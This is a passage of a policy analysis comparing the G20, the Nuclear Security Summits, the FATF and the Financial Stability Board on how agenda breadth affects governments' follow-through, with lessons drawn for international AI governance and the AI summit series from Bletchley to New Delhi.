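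The group has also scored fewer promises per summit recently, about 12 for each of the last three summits in the table compared with about 29 from Seoul to Rome. The argument about limited attention predicts that officials will protect priorities and neglect everything else. The group's scores would not fall if that happened, because it picks priority promises to score. The figure for financial regulation is also old, since the most recent score in Kirton's table is for a promise from 2018.

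Promises may also have become easier to keep, which could have held the scores up while the G20 achieved less. Kirton rates 70% of the Johannesburg commitments as weak and unambitious, because leaders mostly promised to continue what they were already doing.

Annual scores can also miss whether members reach a long-term goal. At Pittsburgh, leaders promised to phase out inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies over the medium term. The New Economics Foundation, a campaigning think tank, reports in *The G20 at a crossroads* (2025) that G20 members provided a record $1.4 trillion in explicit support for fossil fuels in 2022. Energy prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, so 2022 was an unusually bad year. But a government could have scored well on energy promises in most years since Pittsburgh and still ended up spending more on subsidies.

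The survey has weaknesses too. Its respondents were governments judging a forum they belong to, and they may remember the G20 of 2009 fondly because the crisis ended. They also blame geopolitics for the decline they report, so it is hard to say how much of it comes from breadth. The claim that breadth weakened the G20's follow-through is therefore unproven, but the scores are too crude to refute it.

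### The G20's promises about AI

The G20 took up AI as its agenda widened. At Osaka in 2019, leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, a non-binding text drawn from the OECD's AI principles. It covers inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, security and accountability. Raina and Batra trace what followed. Leaders promised at Riyadh in 2020 to keep promoting discussions about AI, and at Rome in 2021 to advance the principles with small businesses in mind. At New Delhi in 2023 they reaffirmed the principles and promised to work together on international governance. In 2025 South Africa added a temporary task force on AI and data, which launched an AI for Africa initiative.

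Raina and Batra's guidelines help explain why the New Delhi promise received a perfect score. A member needed one action to promote international cooperation and one to further discussion of governance, and a single action could count as both. Continuing an old effort counted, and a verbal affirmation could count too. For the next summit, at Rio, the G20 Research Group instead chose a digital promise about online platform transparency. Mary Zelenova, whose work Kirton summarises, lists AI among the topics associated with higher compliance on digital promises. Compliance could be higher because the AI promises are easier to keep.

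There is some evidence that the 2019 principles had an effect. In the survey, 75% of members called them a milestone, but only two said the principles had influenced national policy, and those two gave part of the credit to a Japanese proposal on data flows.

Turobov (2025) read 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 for *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* and found that none described AI governance as a race or rivalry. Each host added new uses of AI, such as farming, hiring and tourism chatbots, but the documents contained little about who owns AI systems or profits from them. Turobov thinks the shared language could constrain what governments do later, but accepts that practical technical cooperation may be limited. The language is probably weak evidence of cooperation, since members could use it without making concessions.

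### The American presidency of 2026

The United States took over the G20 presidency from South Africa on 1 December 2025. Its officials had been planning a smaller G20 since at least July, when a Reuters report in the Daily Dispatch (2025) said that Washington intended to keep only the leaders' summit and the finance meetings. The agenda it adopted was slightly wider. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026) lists three themes, which are cutting regulation, securing affordable energy, and promoting AI and other new technologies. The four working groups cover trade, growth and deregulation, innovation, and "energy abundance".

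AI stayed on the G20's agenda when health, education and climate were cut, but the emphasis changed. The innovation group's job is to identify policy principles that promote AI and other emerging technologies.

The calendar lists meetings for sherpas and finance chiefs but none for ministers of health, agriculture or labour, and the host recognises only the business engagement group. The United States also excluded South Africa, refusing to accredit its delegation for a finance meeting in April, and has invited Poland to the Miami summit. Reuters reported on 3 December that the heads of the IMF and the World Bank were not invited to Miami either (*US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit*, 2026). The UN was also not invited, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud (*IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, 2026).

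#### The case for the narrower agenda

The Stimson Center's *G20 2026* (2025) makes a detailed case for a smaller G20. It describes the larger G20 as expensive and bloated, with senior officials spending weeks on communiqué text that changed little and so many guests at the table that leaders could not talk freely. It argues that the G20 did best in crises and on economic questions. The paper proposes replacing the long declaration with a short list of results and leaving most of the work to finance ministries. Ideally, the G20 would also keep groups on health, climate and food security, focused on financing, though the paper considers the Trump administration unlikely to agree.

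Some people outside the administration also saw merit in cutting back. Reuters' sources said that many members already thought the agenda too large. The South African G20 Presidency's review recommends fewer priorities, shorter declarations and a pause for some working groups, but it supports the American plan only in part. Members listed development, health, food security and climate among the subjects worth keeping. They also broadly agreed that the IMF, the World Bank and the UN should stay involved, partly because these bodies help to monitor commitments.

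#### The case against it

Romero and Patrick accept that some cuts made sense, but distinguish a leaner G20, which concentrates on a few shared goals, from a thinner one that drops commitments members have already made. They also worry that if a host can shut out a member it dislikes, that member's friends may retaliate when they host. Members have objected. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked Washington to reconsider, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump's 2026 G20 Agenda*.

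In *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, Sidiropoulos (2025) says the G20 should spend less time negotiating language, but she objects to an agenda of deregulation, energy and technology, arguing that it ignores financial rules that put poorer countries at a disadvantage. In the same article, James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations says the administration "may be right" that the G20 must return to core economics to stay relevant. But he doubts the administration's motives because it so often prefers to act alone.

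A short agenda also cannot keep other subjects out for long. When finance ministers met in April, they spent much of their time discussing the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran. They issued no joint statement, and the American chair's summary included a promise of further talks on food and fertiliser, although agriculture had no working group.

#### Why 2026 is a poor test of scope

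The effect of the American presidency's narrower agenda will be hard to isolate because scope, membership and the host's attitude all changed at once. If members keep the promises they make at Miami, the short agenda may be the reason, or they may have promised deregulation they were already planning. If they break those promises, the cause could be the narrow agenda, resentment over South Africa, American tariffs or the loss of outside monitors.

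The host's attitude alone can make a large difference. The United States scored only 27% on the Rio commitments, according to Kirton, while the average for all members was 70%. Trump was president for most of the period the score covers. All members were working from the same declaration, so its breadth cannot explain why the United States did so much worse than the others.

Two comparisons might partly separate the causes. Finance ministers kept roughly their usual number of meetings in 2026, so researchers could check whether members keep financial promises better once the other subjects are dropped. Britain hosts in 2027, and South Africa expects to return then. If Britain restores the membership but keeps the agenda short, any change in follow-through between the two years would be some evidence of the effect of membership, though the host will also have changed.

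Neither comparison is possible yet. As of early December 2026, the leaders were still due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami.

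## The Nuclear Security Summits: one subject and an end date

The Nuclear Security Summits had a much narrower agenda than the G20. Leaders of about 50 countries met four times between 2010 and 2016 to discuss how to stop terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. They left most other nuclear questions to other forums. Governments kept most of the promises they made at the first summit. The work slowed after the summits ended, although the subject was as narrow as before.

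### Why leaders kept to one subject

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama announced a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and called for a summit. The United States hosted the first summit in 2010 and the last in 2016. South Korea hosted in 2012 and the Netherlands in 2014.

Terrorists would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) to build a nuclear bomb. Producing either takes a large and expensive industry, which no terrorist group has. But a group that stole enough of the material might be able to build a crude bomb, so the best defence is to guard the material or get rid of it. Laura Holgate, Obama's sherpa for the summits, sets out this reasoning in an essay in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018). At one point more than 50 countries had such material, and many guarded it poorly. No international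 inspectors checked their security, because governments regarded it as their own business.

The organisers thought a meeting of almost 200 leaders would achieve little, so they invited 47 countries in 2010 and 53 from 2012, choosing them to represent a range of regions and views on nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan attended, though none has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran and North Korea did not attend.

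Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have argued for decades about disarmament, the spread of weapons and access to nuclear power. The summit organisers left those arguments to the existing forums in Geneva and New York. Countries that disagreed about disarmament could still agree that terrorists should not have plutonium.

The agenda widened a little in 2012. Leaders added radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, which terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb" that spreads radiation. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, they also discussed how nuclear security relates to the safety of power plants. But they did almost nothing about material in military programmes.

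### House gifts and gift baskets

Every summit issued a communiqué that all participants had to accept. The promises in these texts were qualified with phrases such as "as appropriate". *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) describes them as too vague to track country by country. The promises that could be checked came from individual countries and small groups.

For the 2010 summit, the organisers encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", meaning a specific step that the country would take or had recently taken. About 30 countries offered some 60 house gifts. For example, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and several countries promised to open training centres. Each government chose its own house gift, so nobody else had to agree to it.

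In 2012 groups of countries began to offer "gift baskets", joint statements about what the group would do. Any participant could propose one, and sherpas used their planning meetings to find others willing to sign. According to the Arms Control Association (2014), 42 of the 53 countries signed at least one of the 13 gift baskets offered in Seoul. Some were precise, such as a plan to stop using HEU to produce medical isotopes, while others offered little more than support for a cause.

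Governments then reported, reluctantly, on their progress at the next summit. Before the Seoul summit they rejected a common reporting template, and some objected to reporting at all on promises that were not legally binding. Even so, Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) found in *The Nuclear Security Summit* that more than 90% submitted reports in 2012 and again in 2014. The summits had no penalties, but leaders who made promises in front of each other could expect to meet again two years later.

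### What governments did

Governments had completed about 60% of their 2010 pledges after one year, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), a foundation that helped fund the counting. Cann and colleagues put the figure at about 80% as of February 2012 in their 2012 report, but at more than 90% by the Seoul summit that March in their 2016 report. Some governments finished just before the deadline, as Ukraine did that month, which may explain part of the difference.

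The counts come from the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American non-profits that wanted stronger nuclear security. For 2010, they used public documents to track only the pledges the White House had publicised. For later reports, they relied mainly on what governments wrote about themselves, and sent drafts to embassies so officials could confirm or add details.

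Kutchesfahani and colleagues give a total of more than 935 commitments over the four summits, about 18 per country. But the 90% figure applies only to the 60 or so pledges made in 2010. Nobody calculated a comparable rate for the full total, and the 2018 report does not assess how far countries carried out the gift baskets they signed.

The Toronto method used for the G20 gives half credit for partial compliance, so it would produce different percentages. If governments had completed 60% of the 2010 pledges after a year, their Toronto score would be between 60% (if they had done nothing about the rest) and 80% (if all the rest were under way). G20 summits score between 60% and 85% over a similar period. On this rough comparison, the narrow nuclear forum did not do clearly better in its first year than the broader G20. But the nuclear pledges may have been more demanding, and governments had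 a second year before the next summit.

Some pledges were easy to fulfill. Britain got credit for ratifying a treaty against nuclear terrorism, which it had done seven months before the first summit. Chile's highly enriched uranium had left the country before its president reached Washington. The United States and Russia pledged to sign a protocol on disposing of plutonium and did so at the summit, but two years later they were still negotiating how to verify the disposal.

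Other pledges required more. Ukraine sent away its last highly enriched uranium (HEU) about two years before Russia seized Crimea, with American help that officials expected to cost more than $60 million. Japan and the United States promised in 2014 to remove all the HEU and plutonium from a Japanese research facility, and by the 2016 summit they had moved all of it, more than 500 kilograms.

#### Countries that gave up their material

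The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, and to 22 by 2018. (Supporters of the summits often compare the 22 with the earlier peak of more than 50, but most of that fall happened before the first summit.)

Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that became free of HEU between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them, Serbia, Austria, Jamaica, Uzbekistan and Ghana, did not take part in the summits. The United States had been helping countries remove material since the 1990s. Many of these removals would probably have happened eventually, but the summits gave governments a reason to finish sooner. Mexico and Ukraine finished removing their HEU in the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina announced at the last summit that it had finished.

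#### The amended convention

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered civilian material only while it was moving between countries. In 2005 its members agreed an amendment that also requires them to protect material in storage and use, and to guard nuclear sites against sabotage. Two thirds of the members had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect, but only 34 countries had ratified it when the first summit met.

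The last ratification needed came shortly before the 2016 summit, and the amendment entered into force on 8 May. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) puts the number required at 102, while Kutchesfahani and colleagues put it at 101. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit where Holgate worked before and after her time in government.)

This is probably the summits' most lasting legal result, but they were not its only cause. Of the 53 countries that attended, 18 had ratified the amendment before the first summit, and 47 had by 2018. But 52 countries that did not attend also ratified it after April 2010. Summit governments lobbied other countries to ratify, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was also promoting the amendment. The United States told the 2010 summit that it was speeding up its own ratification, but Congress had still not passed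 the legislation by early 2012.

### The handover to existing organisations

Obama's team never meant the summits to be permanent, and by 2016 leaders were tired of them. At the last summit they adopted five action plans, one each for the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two voluntary groups of countries. One of these groups, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, is led by the United States and Russia and runs exercises and training. The other, the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, began in the G8 and pays for security projects.

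The summit countries were only some of the members of these bodies, so they could not tell the bodies what to do. Instead, they promised to support certain work as members, and the communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2016) made even that support voluntary. Much of the IAEA plan commits governments to "advocate" that the agency continue its existing work.

Thirty-nine countries also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which officials would meet every year to check on the summit promises. The IAEA had already circulated one gift basket, at its signatories' request, so that countries outside the summits could sign it too. In it, 35 countries had promised in 2014 to write the agency's voluntary security guidance into their national rules and to accept peer reviews. China, India and Jordan had joined by the end of the 2016 summit.

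#### Russia's absence

Russia, which has the world's largest stock of nuclear material, did not attend the last summit. It had already stayed away from a planning meeting in October 2014. Its Foreign Ministry complained that the previous hosts would have special rights in drafting the texts, and that small working groups would write plans for organisations with far more members. The ministry called this unacceptable "external interference", TASS reported. By January 2016 the ministry was also saying that no remaining decisions needed heads of government, according to Interfax's *Russia to take no part in Nuclear Security Summit in Washington*.

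The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott* cites a newspaper report in which a diplomat said that tension over Ukraine had also contributed to Russia's decision. But Kenneth Luongo, a former American official, told Reif and Horner (2014) in *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* that he thought Russia had begun to wind down nuclear security cooperation in 2013, before the Ukraine crisis.

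The complaint had some merit, whatever its motive. Officials from several countries told Reif and Horner that other governments had objected to the planning process. After the handover, IAEA members that had not been invited to the summits were reluctant to let summit decisions guide the agency's work.

### After the last summit

Nearly four years later, Roth and Bunn, in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*, reviewed what each organisation had done:

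| Organisation | What continued or improved | What fell short |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Training, guidance and 15 peer reviews | Nuclear security spending fell from €38 million in 2016–17 to €24 million in 2018–19 |
| United Nations | A review meeting on the nuclear terrorism treaty | Few countries attended, and a Security Council review added no new nuclear security work |
| Interpol | Progress in all four areas of its plan | An online course remained unfinished |
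| Global Initiative | Workshops and exercises on smuggling and emergencies | Little work on guarding material and sites |
| Global Partnership | Projects with planned spending of tens of millions of dollars | No rapid-funding scheme and no new members |

Interpol may have done better because the drafters of its plan worked closely with its staff, who used the plan to guide their work. Roth and Bunn conclude that the plans led to little new action overall. Twenty more countries had ratified the amendment, and Nigeria and Ghana had given up their HEU, but governments had made no further international decisions or commitments on nuclear security since 2016.

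Holgate had reached a similar view by 2018. She wrote that momentum had slowed and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' promises. NTI had found earlier that progress slowed in the two years before the last summit.

### How much the narrow scope explains

The narrow scope probably helped by keeping old disputes out. When ministers met at the IAEA in December 2016, they argued about disarmament, military material and who should pay. According to Holgate, the countries arguing were essentially those that had been most active at the summits, although many people had expected the agency's larger membership to cause trouble. The meeting and the summits were both about nuclear security, but a summit host could keep related disputes off the agenda and nobody at the IAEA could, which partly explains the difference.

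The ministers' meeting also lacked heads of government, and the evidence that leaders' attention mattered is stronger. The Contact Group had the same narrow subject as the summits and many of the same officials. Roth and Bunn found that it worked slowly and blamed the loss of deadlines and of access to leaders. Narrow scope was therefore not enough to keep the work going. It may still have helped to attract leaders in the first place, since it is easier to interest a president in one alarming subject with visible results than in a long list. Obama, who had championed the summits, left office nine months after the last one, so it is impossible to say how much of the slowdown came from ending the summits rather than from his departure.

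Letting governments choose their own pledges must also have raised the completion rate. A government that did not want to give up its highly enriched uranium could pledge a training course instead and still report success. Downs and colleagues identified the same problem with shallow treaties.

The scope also left out military programmes, which NTI estimated held 83% of the world's weapons-usable material. NTI proposed a gift basket in which countries would only say that securing this material was important and describe what they were doing about it, but several refused to sign. Leaders might have achieved less on civilian material if they had insisted on discussing military material too, but the high completion rate for 2010 is very little evidence of how secure most of the material was.

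Results differed even between civilian materials discussed at the same summits. Stocks of civilian HEU shrank in many countries, while the world's stock of separated plutonium kept growing. Many research reactors could switch to low-enriched uranium, often with American help. Some countries wanted their plutonium for fuel, and the summits only encouraged them to keep as little as their "national requirements" allowed.

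## The Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board: narrow bodies created by broad summits

The G7 and the G20 created their own specialised bodies for finance, whereas the Nuclear Security Summits handed their work to organisations they did not control. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income. In 2009, during the banking crisis, the G20 turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Neither body can make binding rules, but governments have changed many laws to meet FATF and FSB standards. Both bodies have still had trouble with the largest economies.

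### How the Task Force works

The United States made money laundering a crime in the 1980s, as part of its war on drugs. But if other countries did not do the same, American banks would be at a disadvantage and criminals could use foreign banks instead. So the United States worked with the rest of the G7 and a few other European states to create the Task Force, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. The Task Force had 39 members when she spoke. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow its standards, so they have to meet rules they had little part in writing.

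The standards are 40 recommendations on which acts governments should criminalise and what they should require of banks, such as finding out who their customers are and looking more closely at the riskier ones.

Officials from other governments then assess each country in a peer review known as a mutual evaluation. They rate technical compliance, or whether the country has the right laws and regulations, on four grades from compliant to non-compliant. They separately rate effectiveness, or whether the laws work. A country that requires companies to disclose their real owners could do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness if nobody checks the disclosures.

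A country with too many failing ratings becomes eligible for public listing. The country gets time to improve, and if it does too little, the Task Force publishes its name and the problems it must fix. The current system, which dates from February 2010, has two lists. Most listed countries go on the "grey list", whose official title refers only to improving compliance. The "black list" is for more serious cases. The Task Force can also ask its members to take countermeasures, but at the time of Morse's talk it had done so only against Iran and North Korea.

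The grey list carries no official penalty. Banks react to it because their regulators can fine them for failing to screen risky customers, and such fines came to almost $2 billion in 2021. Banks need to judge which countries are risky, and the list is easy to feed into a model. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. Local banks, which seldom ask for more regulation, start lobbying their government to pass the missing laws.

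The Philippines shows how the pressure can build. International bank lending to the country changed little when the Task Force first put it on the grey list, but fell sharply when the Task Force threatened to move it to the more serious list. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad pushed for new laws.

### Whether listing changes behaviour

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested the effect of listing on whether countries adopt laws that make it a crime to fund terrorists. In her talk, she reported that the probability of adopting a strong law of this kind within 60 months was about 25% for unlisted countries and almost 100% for listed ones.

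In 2009, none of the countries that were later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those that were never listed. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries. Among listed countries, those that depended most on cross-border banking acted fastest, as one would expect if pressure from banks was the cause.

This is good evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but weaker evidence about why. The Task Force chose countries with deficient laws, told them what to fix, and kept them on the list until they fixed it. Diplomatic pressure and clear instructions could therefore explain some of the difference. Nearly every country had a strong law by the time of Morse's talk, so listing may have affected when countries acted more than whether they acted.

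In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference paper they describe as work in progress, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that cast doubt on the market explanation. Governments may act because they expect to lose business, even if they would not lose much, or because being listed beside Iran is embarrassing. If embarrassment is enough, a similar list could work on subjects where banks have no role.

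### Laws without results

Countries have improved their laws much more than their results. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) reviewed the evaluations. The share of countries that had satisfactorily implemented the 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. On company ownership, 52% of countries had the necessary laws, but only 9% met the test for effectiveness, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*.

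A government that wants to get off the list can pass a law fairly quickly. Training investigators and keeping company registers accurate takes years and may upset powerful people. This work is also harder to assess. Morse said that experts disagree about what an effective law looks like and that there is little good data on how much money criminals launder. She found fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after countries adopted comprehensive laws, but warned that those countries may have been taking other steps against terrorism at the same time.

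The method also does unintended damage. Some banks stop serving a whole country because checking each customer there costs more than the business is worth. Morse said that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks were down to one, partly because of the cost of these checks and partly because of other banking rules. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to deal with Vanuatu. The Task Force has asked banks to judge risks more carefully, but it cannot make them keep serving a country.

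### From drug money to cryptocurrency

The Task Force has widened its scope several times since 1989. It began with drug money and extended its standards to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996. After the attacks of September 2001 it added terrorist finance, and *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism* (Zagaris, 2004) describes how governments merged the two sets of controls. The Task Force added the financing of weapons of mass destruction in its 2012 recommendations, and virtual assets such as Bitcoin in 2018 and 2019.

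These additions could use much of the existing system. The September 2001 hijackers received most of their money through ordinary bank transfers, none of which banks had flagged as suspicious. A bank that already checked its customers for drug money could also check them for links to terrorism, and the same assessors could evaluate both. By contrast, when the G20 added tourism and culture, it needed different ministries and working groups.

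The wider scope does not appear to have stopped countries from passing laws. Technical compliance more than doubled between 2012 and 2022, while the Task Force was adding weapons finance and virtual assets to its agenda. But only about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist finance in 2009, eight years after it joined the agenda. About six years later, more than 100 did. The Task Force had introduced its new list in the meantime, while the subject had stayed the same.

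Results may still have suffered. Company ownership is central to the original fight against money laundering, and only 9% of countries were handling it effectively. That could be because officials were busy with newer subjects, or because the problem is hard. According to the Task Force's annual report (FATF, 2025), in 2023–24 it strengthened its standards on recovering criminals' assets, which it had not changed since 1990. It was therefore still working on its original subject, but the gap of more than 30 years suggests that asset recovery was not a priority.

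Virtual assets fit the old method less well because people can transfer them without a bank. Morse said that some countries had banned them, some had regulated them and many had done nothing. Expanding the scope therefore seems less harmful when the same method works for every subject, but the Task Force's record can't prove this because enforcement also grew stronger over the same period.

### How the Board works

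The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, along with international organisations. It identifies risks to the financial system and recommends ways to reduce them, but other bodies write most of the detailed standards. The Basel Committee writes those for banks, and two other organisations cover securities markets and insurance. The Board itself sets the standard for "resolution", which means closing or restructuring a failing financial firm without causing a wider crisis.

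G20 leaders endorsed a framework in 2011 that divides monitoring between the Board and these standard-setters, with closer checks on priority reforms. Members must undergo peer reviews, as the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* explains. Each review examines either one country or one subject across all members. The Board also uses IMF and World Bank assessments and members' self-reports, and it reports regularly to the G20.

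#### A half-finished reform

In the 2008 crisis, governments spent large sums rescuing banks that were too big to fail. The Board and the Basel Committee now identify 29 or 30 such banks each year. A standard the Board issued in 2015 requires these banks to have enough shares and long-term debt to absorb heavy losses, so that investors rather than taxpayers pay if one fails. The Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found that, apart from Brazil, every member that is home to one of these banks or a key host for them had introduced the requirement. All the banks subject to the final minimum in 2022 met it.

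A failing bank may also need emergency cash, even if its investors can cover the losses. Credit Suisse, which was on the list of big banks, ran short of cash in 2023. The Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over, with emergency loans and a public backstop. IMF and World Bank assessments had found gaps in several members' funding arrangements as early as 2018, but the Board had not monitored these arrangements comprehensively.

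The Financial Stability Board finally reviewed emergency funding arrangements in a peer review published in October 2026. The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding* reported that fewer than half of the jurisdictions had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use. Dünya's *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı* reported that only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong, out of 19 countries and territories, fully met the standard. The board, with much the same members, had therefore completed one part of a reform and left another largely undone.

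#### Why reforms have slowed

Members have generally done better on reforms agreed soon after the crisis than on later ones. The examples below come from the 2025 review, which Randal Quarles, a former chair of the Board, led at the G20's request.

| Reform | Agreed | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Trading and reporting of derivatives | 2009 | In force in the countries with most of the market, but the number with full reporting rules had not risen in five years |
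| Loss-absorbing capacity for the biggest banks | 2015 | Nearly complete |
| Final part of Basel III, the main rules on bank capital | 2017 | Due in January 2023. Britain plans to start in 2027, and the US had no timetable |
| Money market funds | 2021 | Seven members had introduced or adjusted policy tools by early 2024 |
| Cryptocurrency and stablecoins | 2023 | Progress on cryptocurrency, but few members had final rules for global stablecoins |

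The review warned against moving on to new priorities before members had finished the old ones. The Board's agenda has grown to include climate risks and a G20 plan, launched in 2020, for cheaper and faster international payments. That plan will probably miss its 2027 targets, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB Publishes Consolidated Progress Report for G20 Roadmap on Cross-Border Payments*. In November 2026 the FSB said in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* that progress would depend partly on national authorities carrying out the plan.

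But the newer reforms have also had less time, and memories of the crisis have faded. The argument that new subjects push out old ones fits Basel III particularly poorly, because G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, more than any other financial reform. The American proposal of 2023 failed because of domestic opposition. The EU and Britain finished their rules on trading risks but delayed applying them, probably partly because they did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American competitors.

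The review's final report, published in October 2026, put most of the blame on national differences in law, markets and policy capacity, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). It also found that the Board had sometimes paid too little attention to these differences. For new risks, it advised the Board to start with broad principles and add detail as it learns more. This would probably make agreement easier, but would also make it harder to tell whether a member had complied.

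### What would carry over to AI

The Board has begun to deal with AI as a financial risk. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). The Board has also been preparing non-binding guidance that, according to Portfolio, would ask financial firms to decide in advance when an AI agent needs human approval. The guidance is about how these firms use AI, so it leaves to others most questions about how developers build frontier systems.

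An AI body could copy the Task Force's recommendations, peer reviews and separate ratings for rules and results, but the grey list would be much harder to copy. A grey-listed country needs foreign banks more than they need it, and the banks have to worry about fines. Frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which have large home markets and plenty of capital. If an AI body declared American oversight deficient, no existing rule would make investors or customers treat American developers as riskier, and many customers would keep buying the best systems available.

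Even the Task Force's record with powerful countries is mixed. Turkey, a member of both the Task Force and the G20, changed its laws after the Task Force threatened to suspend it. But the United States still has gaps in its rules on trusts and property, which Morse said allow people to hide money there. The Board has also been unable to make the United States finish Basel III. A frontier-AI body would face this problem from the start, because its most important members would also be the hardest to punish.

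*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to supply the missing pressure. Drawing on the Task Force and the UN's aviation and shipping agencies, it calls for an international organisation that would certify countries' oversight of AI. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of specialised chips to them. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions more than the grey list, since governments would impose the penalty themselves. It might work on a country that needs foreign chips and export markets. Using it against the United States would be far more expensive, because other countries would have to give up American AI products and risk retaliation.

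*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, follows the Financial Stability Board model. It suggests a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that would work with national regulators and existing standard-setters to spot and contain threats from AI. Such a board would not need a list or penalties, which might make large countries more willing to join. But the Financial Stability Board built on committees of regulators that had been setting standards for decades, and its early reforms followed a crisis that had frightened its members. Few countries yet have a regulator with powers over frontier developers, so an AI board would have much less to coordinate.

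## The AI summit series from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have done much of their joint work on frontier AI at a series of summits that has no peer reviews, no grey list and no permanent staff. They met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The agenda began with the dangers of the most capable systems and grew to include skills, energy, science and economic growth. The summit declarations contained few promises that anyone could check, even when the agenda was narrow. Companies and smaller groups made more specific promises, but these moved away from severe risks as the agenda widened.

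| Summit | Priorities | Place of frontier-AI safety | Signed the main text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Most of the agenda | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | One of three priorities | Nearly 30 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, 2025 | Public interest AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Part of one track in five | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain |
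| New Delhi, 2026 | Skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, economic growth and social good | At most part of one theme in seven | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Nigeria and Turkey, which had signed at Bletchley |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British hosts brought together 28 countries, including China, with the European Union and leading AI companies. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, written for the British research organisation GovAI shortly before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues describe this as the first time such a group had jointly acknowledged "particular safety risks" from frontier AI. The governments also affirmed that they would build risk-based policies, at home and together. That promise is hard to check, because a government can call almost any AI strategy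 risk-based.

Two other results of Bletchley were easier to check. Governments launched the International AI Safety Report, in which a panel of scientists reviews what frontier systems can do and how they might cause harm. The panel published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit and the full report shortly before the Paris summit. Britain also arranged for South Korea and France to host the next two summits, and both took place.

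Seoul was a one-day meeting of about 30 governments. It added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, but its most specific results were still about safety. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, signed the pledges reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which required them to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Several governments also agreed to link their new AI safety institutes in a network.

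China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the one in Seoul. The agenda had barely widened between the two summits, so its breadth is unlikely to explain why China did not sign the second.

### Paris

France planned a much larger summit, inviting about 90 countries and holding two "Science Days", a cultural weekend and dozens of side events around the two official days. Its organisers divided the agenda into five tracks and put safety under the track on trust.

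In practice, safety got even less attention than this suggests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, gives a bleak account of the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Companies' safety frameworks were due at the summit, but participating organisations had to arrange presentations about them in hotels around the city. Discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Meanwhile, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president announced a €200 billion fund.

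According to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI covered only civilian uses, as earlier summit texts had. The series therefore left out military AI throughout, much as the Nuclear Security Summits left out most military material.

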